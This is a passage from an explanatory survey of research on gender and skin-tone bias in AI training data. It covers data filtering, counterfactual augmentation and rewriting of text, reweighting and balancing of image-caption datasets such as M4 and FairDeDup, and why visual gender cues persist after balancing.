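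Ghate and colleagues used CC12M as the baseline because they expected it to produce the least bias. The dataset's curators had replaced people's names with a generic word for "person". Models trained on data selected by a data filtering network, a neural network trained to pick good image-caption pairs, had effect sizes 0.608 higher than the baseline. Models trained on seven other groups of datasets, including LAION and DataComp, had effect sizes 0.314 to 0.399 higher. Filtering networks were therefore associated with more bias than the other methods, by about 0.2 to 0.3. The rest of the 0.608 is a difference between CC12M and nearly all the other datasets.

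Ghate and colleagues' results show a correlation between finished models. The models' datasets differ in sources and languages as well as filters, and the regression can't separate these differences. Ghate and colleagues call their results strong evidence that bias amplification often starts with data curation. Wang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that filtering itself changes a model, because they varied the filter while keeping the model's design and the amount of data the same.

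The tests also measure bias narrowly, by which group's embeddings are closer to pleasant words or images, and none of them concerns occupations. Eight of the 26 compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons, rather than groups of people. These gave some of the largest effects, and a model could score higher on them just by representing ordinary associations more clearly. In the gender tests, a positive score means that women are closer to "pleasant" than men are. The coefficient of 0.608 pools all the tests, so it doesn't show that filtering networks make a model more likely to link men with engineering or light skin with any particular trait.

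### How OpenAI corrected its filters for DALL·E 2

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) reports a direct test of filtering on an image generator. The company had trained classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. It set them to miss as few of these images as possible, even if that meant removing many acceptable ones. They removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images didn't break OpenAI's rules.

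To check the effect, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. OpenAI didn't publish those counts, but it found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. It suggested that the web images may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased.

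OpenAI then gave the remaining images different weights in training. The steps were these:

1. Take equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets.
2. Train a classifier to estimate which of the two datasets an image came from.
3. Use its estimate to weight each image in the filtered dataset:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data, the image gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so it counts four times as much in training as an image with a weight of 1.

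In the earlier example with 458 men and 390 women, a classifier that could detect only gender would give each image of a woman a weight of 0.50 ÷ 0.46, or about 1.09, and each image of a man 0.50 ÷ 0.54, or about 0.93. Each group would then count as 424 images. OpenAI used a simple classifier, built on a small CLIP model, so that it would respond to broad categories of image. A classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give every remaining image the same weight, which would leave the imbalance unchanged.

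After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values. OpenAI also trained its filtered model further with the new weights, and the model's output became much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts where OpenAI had seen a problem.

This is good evidence that a developer can undo much of the gender skew that a filter adds. But the method aims only to restore the original dataset's proportions, so any earlier skew remains, and it can't bring back kinds of picture that the filter removed entirely. Caption words are also an imperfect measure of who appears in the images. In Hong and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs with "woman" or "women" in the caption passed the CLIP filter, about twice the average pass rate, even though women's share of the faces fell. OpenAI's post gives no comparable results for skin tone.

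### The case for filtering

Leaving data unfiltered also has drawbacks. OpenAI's filtered model produced fewer violent and sexual images when users asked for them, and an unfiltered model might produce such images even in response to innocent prompts. Filtering can also reduce bias, as Trhlik and colleagues found when they removed toxic sentences from the training text of small language models.

Filters also make training more effective. Many web images are paired with captions that have little to do with them, and *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves mathematically that using an already trained model to remove such pairs can help. For text, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports that quality classifiers improve a model's performance on later tasks but don't necessarily make it better at predicting the texts used to define "high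 quality".

A filter can be fairly selective. Anthropic scored pretraining documents for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold to reduce a model's dangerous abilities. It found no significant drop in the model's performance on general knowledge, code or prose. Those tests would not detect a change in how often the data mention women.

Removing as much toxic text as possible may not be the best policy. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), adding toxic text to the pretraining data made the original model more toxic, but made it less toxic once the researchers steered its outputs. They argue that a model trained on some toxic text is easier to correct. They measured toxicity, so it is an open question whether the same is true of gender or skin-tone bias.

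### What developers disclose

Outsiders can seldom check how a company's filters affect different groups. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and related datasets, and found that developers now tend not to publish their filtering code or its results. They list ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports don't mention filtering for harmful content. In its report on the Gemma model, Google says only that it used rules and classifiers to remove "harmful or low-quality content".

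One exception is Dolma, an open dataset whose developers tested how their toxicity classifier treated different English dialects. Another is OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which again discusses how filtering affects women, citing sexualised images in the data and possible bias in the filter. The survey covers models from 2024 or earlier, so it can't show what developers of the newest models disclose. A useful disclosure would briefly state what share of each group's images or mentions passed each filter and how the developer identified the groups.

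## Rebalancing and rewriting text before training

A developer can change the people described in training text instead of removing the text. The best-known method is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of training sentences with the gendered words swapped. Nearly all the experiments concern gender. A few also cover race, but none tests for skin-tone bias.

### Swapping the gendered words

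Take the sentences "The engineer said he was late" and "Her manager praised her". A program would augment them like this:

1. It checks each word against a list of gendered pairs, such as he/she and man/woman. It finds "he" in the first sentence and "her" twice in the second.
2. It replaces "he" with "she", which gives "The engineer said she was late".
3. "Her" has two possible partners, so the program checks the grammar. The first "her" shows possession and the second is an object, which gives "His manager praised him".
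4. It adds the two new sentences to the training text and keeps the originals.

Suppose 90 sentences about engineers use "he" and 10 use "she". Adding the copies makes 100 of each. If the program does this for the whole text, "he" and "she" become equally common overall and with every occupation, so representation bias and association bias both fall to zero for those two words.

Gendered words are harder to swap in real text. "Her" can become "him" or "his", and one program that Qian, Ross and colleagues tested in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) changed "kiss her friends cheek" to "kiss him friends cheek". In the other direction, "his" can become "her" or "hers".

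Names are also a problem, because swapping only the listed words could turn a passage about Queen Elizabeth into one about a king called Elizabeth. An early solution was to leave a word alone if it refers to a named person. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, point out that this can backfire. If a text calls Tom a powerful executive and then refers to him as "he", the program adds an unchanged copy of the passage, so the link between "he" and "executive" appears twice.

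They also swap names, using fixed pairs drawn from 2,500 male and 2,500 female names in US Social Security records. The two names in a pair need to be about equally common and equally specific to their gender. If "Taylor", which both men and women use, were paired with "John", a male Taylor would become John and stay male. If "James" were paired with the much rarer "Sybil", most of the Sybils in the new text would appear in passages originally about men, and a model could learn to treat "Sybil" as a male name.

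Some swaps produce sentences that are grammatical but false. "She was pregnant" becomes "he was pregnant", and words such as "breastfeed" have no natural counterpart. Qian's software turned a passage about Queen Victoria into one about a King Victor, who never existed. A false sentence can still weaken a stereotype, but the model also learns facts from this text. Word lists can also add bias. Hall Maudslay and colleagues criticise an earlier list for pairing "manager" with "manageress", which treats "manager" as a male word.

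In languages with grammatical gender, swapping a gendered word affects the rest of the sentence. To change the director's gender in the French sentence "Le directeur est content", a program has to produce "La directrice est contente", in which only the verb stays the same. It also has to keep the gender of words for objects, such as "la table". Zmigrod and colleagues developed a method for such languages in 2019. According to *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023), it uses the grammatical structure of each sentence and the dictionary form of each word.

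### Adding copies or replacing the originals

Adding copies makes the text longer and changes its statistics. For example, almost every word appears an even number of times, and hardly any word appears only once. Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore propose counterfactual data substitution, which swaps the gendered words in a random half of the documents and discards the originals. The 100 engineers in the earlier example would become about 50 men and 50 women, in the same amount of text. Swapping every document would only reverse the skew, to 10 men and 90 women.

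The researchers compared these methods by training word embeddings on news articles and on Wikipedia. The table gives the effect size, d, from two embedding association tests. A positive d means male words are closer to maths or science, and female words to the arts.

| Change to the text | News, maths/art | News, science/arts | Wikipedia, maths/art | Wikipedia, science/arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
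| None | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| Copies, names ignored | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| Copies, words that refer to named people left alone | 1.16 | 1.46 | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| Copies, names swapped too | −0.49 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 1.54 |
| Half the documents replaced, names swapped too | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 1.37 |

On the news articles, leaving references to named people unchanged removed much less bias than ignoring names, as the example of Tom suggests. Swapping the names worked best. On Wikipedia, every method left an effect size above 1. Because the effect size, d, is the difference divided by the spread of the scores, it can stay high even when the remaining difference is small, so these figures don't show how much of the association remained.

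Some gender information survived. The researchers took words that had leaned strongly towards one gender in the original Wikipedia embeddings and trained a classifier to predict which gender each word had leaned towards. After they had replaced half the documents and swapped the names, the classifier was right for 88.9% of the words, compared with 50% for guessing. One reason may be that words with male associations, such as "football" and "business", can stay close to each other after losing their direct links to "he". Not all such links are harmful, since "engineer" and "car" would be related even if engineering had no gender stereotype.

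### Rewriting with a language model

Qian and colleagues replaced the word list with a model that rewrites whole passages, a method they call perturbation augmentation. To train it, they paid 524 crowdworkers to rewrite 98,583 pieces of text so that a person's gender, race or age changed and everything else stayed the same. About 70% of the rewrites changed gender and 15% changed race. The trained model can then alter a large body of text:

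1. Software takes a passage of 256 tokens and finds the words that indicate someone's gender, race or age.
2. It picks one of those words and a new group at random. For gender, the groups are man, woman, and non-binary or unspecified.
3. The model rewrites the passage, changing the chosen word and the other words that refer to the same person.
4. The new passage replaces the old one, so the amount of text stays the same.

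The new group always differs from the old one, so the method doesn't aim for equal numbers. If each of the 100 engineers, 90 men and 10 women, is in a separate passage and the model changes the gender of all of them, the 90 men would become, on average, 45 women and 45 people of non-binary or unspecified gender. The 10 women would become 5 men and 5 people in that third group. The result is 5 men, 45 women and 50 others. In practice the shift is smaller, because many passages mention several people and the model changes only one.

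The researchers trained a model, FairBERTa, on the rewritten text and compared it with RoBERTa, which has the same design. HolisticBias, one of their tests, compares the probabilities of sentences that describe people in different ways. Its score is the percentage of comparisons with a significant difference, so lower is better. For CrowS-Pairs, a score of 50 is ideal.

| Test | RoBERTa, 16 GB of text | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
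|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| HolisticBias, race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |

The clearest improvement was in gender bias on HolisticBias with 16 GB of text. With 160 GB, the improvement was less than a third as large. The 160 GB comparison is also less reliable because its RoBERTa model came from another team, and differences in training could have affected the scores. On CrowS-Pairs, the gender improvement at 16 GB was one sentence pair out of 262. Average accuracy on ordinary language tasks stayed within 0.4 points of RoBERTa's.

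The evidence that rewriting reduces racial bias is weak. HolisticBias shows a small improvement, while CrowS-Pairs shows no change at 16 GB and a worse score at 160 GB. The race categories came from the US census, so the rewriting didn't target complexion. Race is also harder than gender to change automatically. Most English text about a person includes a gendered pronoun but may not mention race, and "black" and "white" often describe objects.

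### The BabyLM experiments

Changing the pretraining text means training a new model for every test, so such experiments have been rare. Trhlik and colleagues reduced the computation needed by using a BabyLM, a small language model trained on about 100 million words, many of them from children's books and speech addressed to children. Each run took about 30 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), compared with more than 500 for the language model BERT. The training text had twice as many male words as female ones.

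To check that the small model was a fair substitute for BERT, the researchers applied several debiasing methods to already pretrained versions of both. The resulting changes in bias and performance matched closely, with a correlation of 0.98. That figure is probably too high, because it comes from only a few methods and a statistical technique that combines the measures in whatever way maximizes the correlation. The check also didn't include changes to the pretraining text, the focus of the later experiments.

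For counterfactual data augmentation, the researchers added a swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which made the text 59% larger. In a control run, they duplicated the same number of random sentences instead. They also tried Qian's rewriting model, limited to gender and race. They tried deleting the 3.39% of sentences that classifiers had marked as toxic or hateful, and tried having a larger language model, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrite those sentences politely instead. They measured bias as the average of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and performance mainly as knowledge of grammar.

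| Change to the text | Effect on bias | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped copies added | Clear reduction | Slower learning at first, close to normal by the end |
| Random sentences duplicated (control) | Small reduction | Similar loss to swapping |
| Passages rewritten with a different gender or race | Larger reduction than swapping | Small gain |
| Toxic sentences deleted | Significant reduction | Slight loss |
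| Equal number of non-toxic sentences deleted (control) | Less reduction than deleting toxic ones | Similar loss to deleting toxic ones |
| Toxic sentences rewritten politely | Small reduction | Slight gain |

The paper presents these results as curves without final scores, so they are better for ranking the methods than for predicting how much bias each would remove. Repeating the swapping experiment from several random starting points gave similar results.

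Every run had the same number of training steps, so with 59% more text the model went through it about 12.6 times instead of 20. Fewer passes may explain the slower learning, since the model also learned more slowly in the control with duplicated text. Duplication lowered bias only slightly, so most of the reduction came from the swaps.

Rewriting passages to change people's gender or race had no such control. The rewriting model altered 85% of passages, and the researchers suspect that it also repaired clumsy sentences, which could explain the better performance. A fairer comparison would have included passages that the model tidied up without changing anyone's gender or race. The rewrites also changed gender far more often than race (79% of passages compared with 6%).

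Deleting toxic sentences worked better than having Llama rewrite them politely. A polite version can still express the same stereotype, because the researchers told Llama to keep the meaning. They suggest that Llama may also have added its own biases. Deletion, however, can remove one group's text more often than another's.

### Changing pronouns partway through training

Researchers can also save computing power by going back to a saved version of a partly trained model, changing the text that comes next and resuming training. They can then compare the result with the original run. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues did this in *Pythia* (2023) with four language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They repeated the last 7% of training with every masculine pronoun changed to a feminine one, and also tried the last 21% with a model of 1.4 billion parameters.

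Stereotyped answers on WinoBias became less common in all four models. The largest model overcorrected and favoured pronouns that contradicted the stereotype. Scores on CrowS-Pairs also improved, and the models became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

This experiment shows that pronouns in the training text affect measured bias, but it didn't balance them. The text used in the last part of training contained no masculine pronouns. A model that preferred "she" for every job would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of male and female stereotypes, and would look unbiased. Such a preference can't explain why the largest model went past neutral, but it could explain some of the improvement in the others.

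Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a more targeted change to OLMo 2, a family of open language models. They found the WinoBias sentences on which a partly trained model showed bias, identifying the right person when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and the wrong one when it didn't. They then searched the text the model had most recently trained on for documents that mentioned the occupations in those sentences. In documents with stereotypically male jobs, they made all the masculine pronouns feminine. In a separate run, they did the reverse for stereotypically female jobs.

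| Model | Jobs | Training steps repeated | Documents changed | Tokens changed | WinoBias pairs tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Stereotypically male | 5,500–6,000 | 12.1% | 0.6% | 82 |
| 1B | Stereotypically female | 5,500–6,000 | 7.1% | 0.7% | 91 |
| 7B | Stereotypically male | 2,000–2,150 | 7.7% | 0.4% | 29 |
| 7B | Stereotypically female | 2,000–2,150 | 4.5% | 0.4% | 18 |

The gap in accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences shrank in all four cases but didn't disappear. The reduction was larger in the 1B model, which had started out more biased. The smallest test had only 18 pairs, so a single different answer moves the gap by 5.6 percentage points. Results also vary between training runs, so the researchers trained on each version of the text, including the original, three times.

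These results support the Pythia findings and rule out a general preference for "she" as an explanation for them, because the OLMo models had to choose an occupation for a given pronoun. The researchers also changed less than 1% of the tokens. Some of those changes were probably irrelevant, since they replaced every matching pronoun in a document, even if it referred to someone other than the engineer or nurse.

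The remaining gap may come from earlier text, which the researchers left unchanged. They measured bias immediately after training on the altered text. Neither study then resumed training on ordinary text, so it is unclear how quickly the old associations would come back.

### Balanced text for a model that is already trained

Developers who can't repeat pretraining can continue it on a small balanced dataset. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, collected about 3,200 news sentences that contained "he" or "she" and one of 60 occupations. They added a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped, then trained three BERT-type models on the combined set for 200 passes.

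They then compared the probabilities of the two pronouns in sentences such as "[blank] dreams of being a good engineer". For each occupation, they averaged the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities and took the absolute value. The score is the average of these values over all 60 occupations, so a score of 1 means that one pronoun is typically twice as probable as the other. For the smaller of two BERT models, the he/she score fell from 1.27 to 0.08, equivalent to a drop in the ratio from about 2.4 to about 1.06. In a separate version of the model trained on sentences with "his" and "her", the score for those words fell from 2.51 to 0.36.

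These are large reductions, but the same 60 occupations appeared in the training sentences and in the test. The models may have learned to treat those jobs equally without becoming less biased about others. The swapping was also imperfect, and in one published example it changed "this guy" to "this feminine".

Training on crudely swapped sentences can make a model worse at language. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by having a larger model, Llama 3 8B, rephrase each swapped sentence with more natural context. They estimate how uncertain the smaller model is about the meaning of each new sentence, discard the most uncertain 30%, and train the smaller model on the rest.

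The table gives gender scores for two of the five models tested. A bias score of 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage of StereoSet items in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one.

| Model | Version | StereoSet bias | CrowS-Pairs bias | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original | 59.95 | 58.01 | 79.87 |
| BERT | Plain swapping | 58.55 | 54.96 | 68.41 |
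| BERT | Swapping with context | 57.75 | 53.43 | 78.67 |
| GPT-2 | Original | 63.17 | 51.52 | 77.46 |
| GPT-2 | Plain swapping | 57.34 | 50.01 | 69.61 |
| GPT-2 | Swapping with context | 56.13 | 50.76 | 75.25 |

The added context helps mainly by preserving most of the model's language ability, and it makes little difference to bias. On CrowS-Pairs, the two BERT versions trained on swapped text differ by only four of 262 sentence pairs, and GPT-2 did slightly better with plain swapping. When the researchers trained the models further to identify people's occupations from biographies, both kinds of swapping gave similar gender gaps.

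### Later training and full-scale models

Most of these experiments stop before the further training that a finished product would receive. Qian and colleagues tested whether the effect of rewriting pretraining text lasts through such training. They trained FairBERTa and RoBERTa on five language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, then changed the gender, race or age of people in the test examples and counted how often each model's answer changed.

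With 160 GB of pretraining text, answers changed 4.66% of the time for RoBERTa and 3.57% for FairBERTa, so some of the benefit remained. When the researchers also rewrote the text for the five tasks, the figures were 3.23% and 3.19%, so rewriting the pretraining text added almost nothing to the effect of rewriting the much smaller task datasets. With 16 GB, rewriting the pretraining text still lowered the figure from 4.08% to 3.39%. The test may favour FairBERTa, because the same rewriting model produced its training text and the altered test examples. The results also combine gender, race and age, so the benefit for each is unknown.

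None of these studies tested a model after instruction tuning, the training that turns it into a chat assistant. That training could hide or undo an earlier improvement. The benchmarks are also simple, so a better score may not mean fairer decisions.

The papers also don't name a developer that has rebalanced the text for a full-scale commercial model. Qian and colleagues cite a count from Google's PaLM, a large language model from 2022, whose training text had five and a half times as many references to "he" or "him" as to "she" or "her". At that scale, replacing text would be more practical than adding copies, which would make the dataset much larger. But rewriting the text with a model would require processing the whole dataset before training, and would produce too many errors like "King Victor" for people to check.

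## Rebalancing the images and captions a model learns from

Changing a man into a woman in a photograph is harder for a program than changing "he" to "she" in text. Developers who want more balanced images therefore give some pictures more weight in training, discard some, or add new ones. Most of the experiments studied perceived gender, and a few also measured skin tone.

### Why rare combinations limit reweighting

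Take again the dataset of 80 men, 16 of them captioned "engineer", and 20 women, one of them captioned "engineer". To remove both representation bias and association bias, the women's images need the same total weight as the men's and the same share of engineers. That means a weight of 16 for female engineers and 64 for other women. In general:

weight of each image = total weight its group should have ÷ number of images in the group

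The one female engineer gets a weight of 16 ÷ 1 = 16, and each of the other 19 women gets 64 ÷ 19, or about 3.4. Both biases are now zero, but half of the weight for "engineer" comes from a single photograph. If the woman in it wears a yellow helmet, the model may learn that female engineers wear yellow helmets.

Discarding images avoids this. A developer could keep all 20 women, one male engineer and 19 other men, so that each gender has 20 images and engineers appear in 5% of each group. Both biases are again zero, but the dataset shrinks from 100 images to 40, and the number of engineers falls from 17 to two.

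Reweighting images is harder when balancing skin tone as well as gender, because some combinations may have no images at all. Suppose a dataset has pictures of 20 women, five of whom have dark skin, and the only female engineer isn't one of those five. Reweighting can't add a dark-skinned female engineer, because there is no such picture to count more often. Balancing gender and skin tone separately can hide this kind of gap. For example, a set of 50 light-skinned women and 50 dark-skinned men is half female and half dark-skinned, but it contains no dark-skinned women.

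Web datasets are so large that few combinations of occupation, gender and skin tone are missing entirely. But when a combination is rare, a classifier's mistakes can outnumber the real examples. If 50 of 10,000 pictures of engineers show dark-skinned women, and the classifier finds all 50 but wrongly adds 1% of the other pictures, about two-thirds of the resulting group are mistakes. Giving that group a high weight in training also increases the influence of those mistakes.

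### Multi-Modal Moment Matching

OpenAI's weights for DALL·E 2 only restored the proportions of the unfiltered data. In 2024, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an algorithm that aims for whatever shares the developer chooses. Multi-Modal Moment Matching, or M4, gives each image-caption pair a weight q between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping it. As before, sₖ is 1 when a pair shows group k, yᵣ is 1 when it carries label r, and πₖ is the group's target share. The weights should satisfy two sets of constraints, where ε and δ are small tolerances:

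|average of q × (sₖ − πₖ)| ≤ ε, for every group k

|average of q × (sₖ − πₖ) × yᵣ| ≤ δ, for every group k and label r

The constraints with ε keep each group's overall share near its target. Those with δ do the same within each label, so if women are half of the people in the data, they are also about half of the engineers and half of the nurses. In the 100-image example, with a target of 0.5 for women, the overall average starts at (20 × 0.5 − 80 × 0.5) ÷ 100 = −0.30. In the 40-image version, the averages for both constraints are zero.

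The procedure has four steps:

1. An image classifier records the perceived gender and occupation in each picture, and a text search looks for them in the caption. The researchers keep the two sets of labels apart because they can disagree. In one of their examples, the caption describes a male doctor and the classifier sees a woman.
2. The algorithm goes through the pairs one by one and keeps a running penalty for each constraint, which grows while the data violate it. Pairs that add to a violation lose weight, and pairs that reduce it gain weight.
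3. The algorithm settles on the weights that minimise ½ × average of u × (q − η)² + V × total violation. Here η is the share of the data to keep, u is higher for pairs the developer especially wants to preserve, and V sets how strictly to enforce the constraints.
4. The developer keeps each pair with probability q and trains on the result.

The researchers could keep 90% of their data, compared with 40% in the small example, partly because most web images show neither a man nor a woman and the algorithm can leave most of those in. In one demonstration, the target for each gender was only 12% of all image-caption pairs.

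M4 can also balance proxies, such as objects that usually appear with one gender. Even if half of the pilots in the data are women, a model may still associate pilots with men, because cockpits resemble other machines and machines usually appear with men. The researchers therefore made a second balanced dataset, in which they also used the algorithm to try to remove the link between gender and 42 objects, such as briefcases, computers and helmets. They got the list from a language model. The researchers acknowledge that balancing an incomplete list can sometimes strengthen the link between gender and the model's predictions.

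### Results from more than 150 models

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained over 150 CLIP models on original data, balanced data or data with balanced proxies, each on up to a billion image-caption pairs. A typical run took 1.3 days on 64 of Google's specialised chips. Their balancing method, M4, can also balance groups defined by the Monk skin-tone scale, but these experiments covered only perceived gender.

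The researchers measured representation bias by comparing the average probabilities of "man" and "woman" over 8,000 random ImageNet pictures. Balancing the data brought the two averages closer together, but training for longer on the original data didn't. Balancing proxies helped further, especially in models with longer embeddings and more training.

Some models switched between the original and balanced datasets partway through training. Using balanced data for the last 10% of training largely corrected the representation bias, but a model that ended its training on the original data regained much of it.

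Association bias between gender and occupations responded more slowly. It fell gradually as a model spent more time training on balanced data, whether that training came first or last. Balancing proxies as well gave worse results than balancing only gender and occupation, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy all the constraints at once. A short final round of balanced training can therefore correct a model's general tendency to favour "man", but weakening its link between men and engineering takes much longer. The researchers recommend using balanced data from the start.

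Balancing also made the models better, on average, at classifying pictures but worse at matching pictures with captions. This happened because the data now had fewer examples of people, after the algorithm removed about a quarter of the "adult" labels. Few pictures in ImageNet, a classification test, are labelled as showing people, while about 40% of the images in COCO, a standard matching test, have captions that mention them. Removing image-caption pairs with people at random, without balancing, led to the same gains and losses.

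The researchers avoided this loss when they trained SigLIP, a newer type of CLIP model, on 10 billion examples after removing pairs whose captions didn't match their images. With balancing, its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and its score for finding the right COCO caption rose from 86.0% to 87.1%.

Researchers measured SigLIP's association bias by showing it a man and a woman and asking which one had a given job. For the occupation with the largest gap, the model trained without balancing chose one gender about 69% of the time on one set of face photographs, compared with about 65% for the model trained with balancing. Improvements on two other photo sets were also modest. The balanced data included proxies, which had made association bias worse in the CLIP tests, so balancing only gender and occupation might have worked better.

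### Use in a released model

M4 has since been used to filter the training data for a released product, the family of open Google DeepMind models described in *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025). One of the original SigLIP models matched more than 85% of random pictures with "men" rather than "women", a representation bias of about 35.5%. In the SigLIP 2 model of the same size and resolution, the bias was 7.3%, a split of roughly 57 to 43. Larger models tended to have less of this bias.

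The new models also differ from the old ones in their training methods and the languages of their data, so balancing may not explain the whole improvement. The developers also used M4 to reduce association bias, but their fairness results don't include a test of gender and occupation, or of skin tone. They compared accuracy across household incomes and world regions, where the new models were little or no better.

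It is also unclear how much of the benefit remains after other developers train these models further. *From Global to Local* (2025) cites an experiment in which bias from pretraining affected the finished vision models only when the later training data were scarce or biased. If that result holds more generally, balanced pretraining would matter most to developers whose own data are scarce or biased.

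### Choosing which duplicates to keep

Web datasets contain many near-copies, which developers remove to make training cheaper. SemDeDup, a standard method, uses a CLIP model to convert the images to embeddings, then groups these into clusters. Within each cluster, it treats images that are similar enough as duplicates and keeps only the one farthest from the cluster's centre. Two different photographs of doctors can count as duplicates, so the choice of which image to keep can change which people remain in the data.

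FairDeDup, by Slyman and others, changes only which duplicate image is kept. It uses written descriptions of 110 kinds of people, which combine age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. It finds the description that the images kept so far match least, then keeps the duplicate that matches that description best. It does this separately in each cluster, so it can't make up for a shortage of female doctors by keeping more female nurses.

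Slyman's team trained one CLIP model on all the available data from LAION-400M and two on versions the methods had cut by half. They tested how often each model recognised people's roles in photographs. The table shows how much this rate differed between groups, in percentage points, across 52 roles. Light skin means Monk tones 1–4 and dark skin means 6–10.

| Gap | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
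|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, average | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Gender, largest | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Skin tone, average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Skin tone, largest | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |

FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup in every row, but both of its average gaps were still slightly larger than with training on all the data. It mostly limits the harm from removing duplicates, and it adds almost no time, since choosing the images took about an hour. The differences in the averages are small enough that chance in training could explain them. These are gaps in accuracy, so they don't show whether the model links men or light skin with particular jobs.

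FairDeDup uses a CLIP model to measure how well images match descriptions such as "dark-skinned woman", so that model's biases affect which images it keeps. It chooses only among images in the same cluster, so it can't help if the clusters already separate the groups, for example if male and female dancers fall into different clusters.

### Gender cues that survive balancing

Equal counts don't guarantee an unbiased model. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) removed pictures from COCO until each labelled object appeared about equally often with men and with women. They trained one model to recognise the objects and a second to guess a person's gender from the first model's output. They tested the second model on equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

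| | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 22,826 | 6,156 |
| Gender guessed from the correct object labels | 67.7% | 53.2% |
| Gender guessed from the model's output | 70.5% | 63.2% |
| Bias amplification (points) | 9.9 | 10.4 |

Amplification here is the extra accuracy from using the model's output instead of the correct labels, after adding random errors to the labels so that they are no more accurate than the model. Balancing made the output less revealing, but amplification stayed about the same. A second dataset, of actions such as cooking, gave a similar result (20.5 points before and 21.6 after). The loss of data also lowered the COCO model's average precision from 58.2% to 48.2%.

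Wang and colleagues think unlabelled features explain this. Suppose a dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking pictures but are not labelled. The model may learn to use children as a sign of cooking. If children appear more often with women in the dataset as a whole, the model will predict cooking too often for women.

Too many features of a picture correlate with gender to balance them all. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to tell pictures of men from pictures of women after hiding most of the information. A classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random picture of a woman as more likely to be female than a random picture of a man, so guessing would score 50%. On COCO, the score was 70.8% when a rectangle covered the person, 58.0% with only the size, shape and position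 of that rectangle, and 58.0% with only the picture's average colour.

This is partly because many of the men were on grassy sports fields, while women were more often close to the camera. The researchers repeated the tests on data with equal numbers of men and women, again hiding the person or the background, and found similar results. A list of proxies such as M4's can include briefcases and helmets, but not every colour, pose and camera distance.

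Meister and colleagues conclude that developers can't remove all of these cues without removing objects the model needs to recognise. They recommend that developers decide which cues are acceptable for a given use. A cue does not always cause harm, and their experiments measured whether cues exist, not how they affect a finished model.

### Painting different people into the same scenes

If men and women appear in exactly the same scenes, nobody has to list the background cues. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, create such scenes by masking the person in a photograph and using a diffusion model to paint in a man or a woman. They make 30 versions of each, then use software to pick the one that best fits the description and best preserves the original objects and colours.

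The researchers compared this with ordinary rebalancing, using an object-recognition model trained on COCO. They measured "men guessed per woman" on test pictures with the person hidden, where an unbiased model would score 1. Leakage is how much more the model's output reveals about gender than the correct labels do, and is ideally 0.

| Training data | Average precision | Men guessed per woman | Leakage |
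|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Rare combinations repeated | 62.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| Common combinations removed | 58.3 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Original plus painted images | 66.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Painted images only | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

Training only on painted images produced the least bias and barely reduced accuracy. Mixing them with the originals worked less well because it created a new cue for gender. Men outnumber women in COCO, so most of the added pictures had a painted woman, and the model learned to treat traces of editing as a sign of a woman. When the researchers repainted random body parts in the test pictures, without changing anyone's gender, this model's ratio of predicted men to women fell from 3.7 to 1.5. The ratio hardly changed for the model trained only on painted images (1.9 and 1.8).

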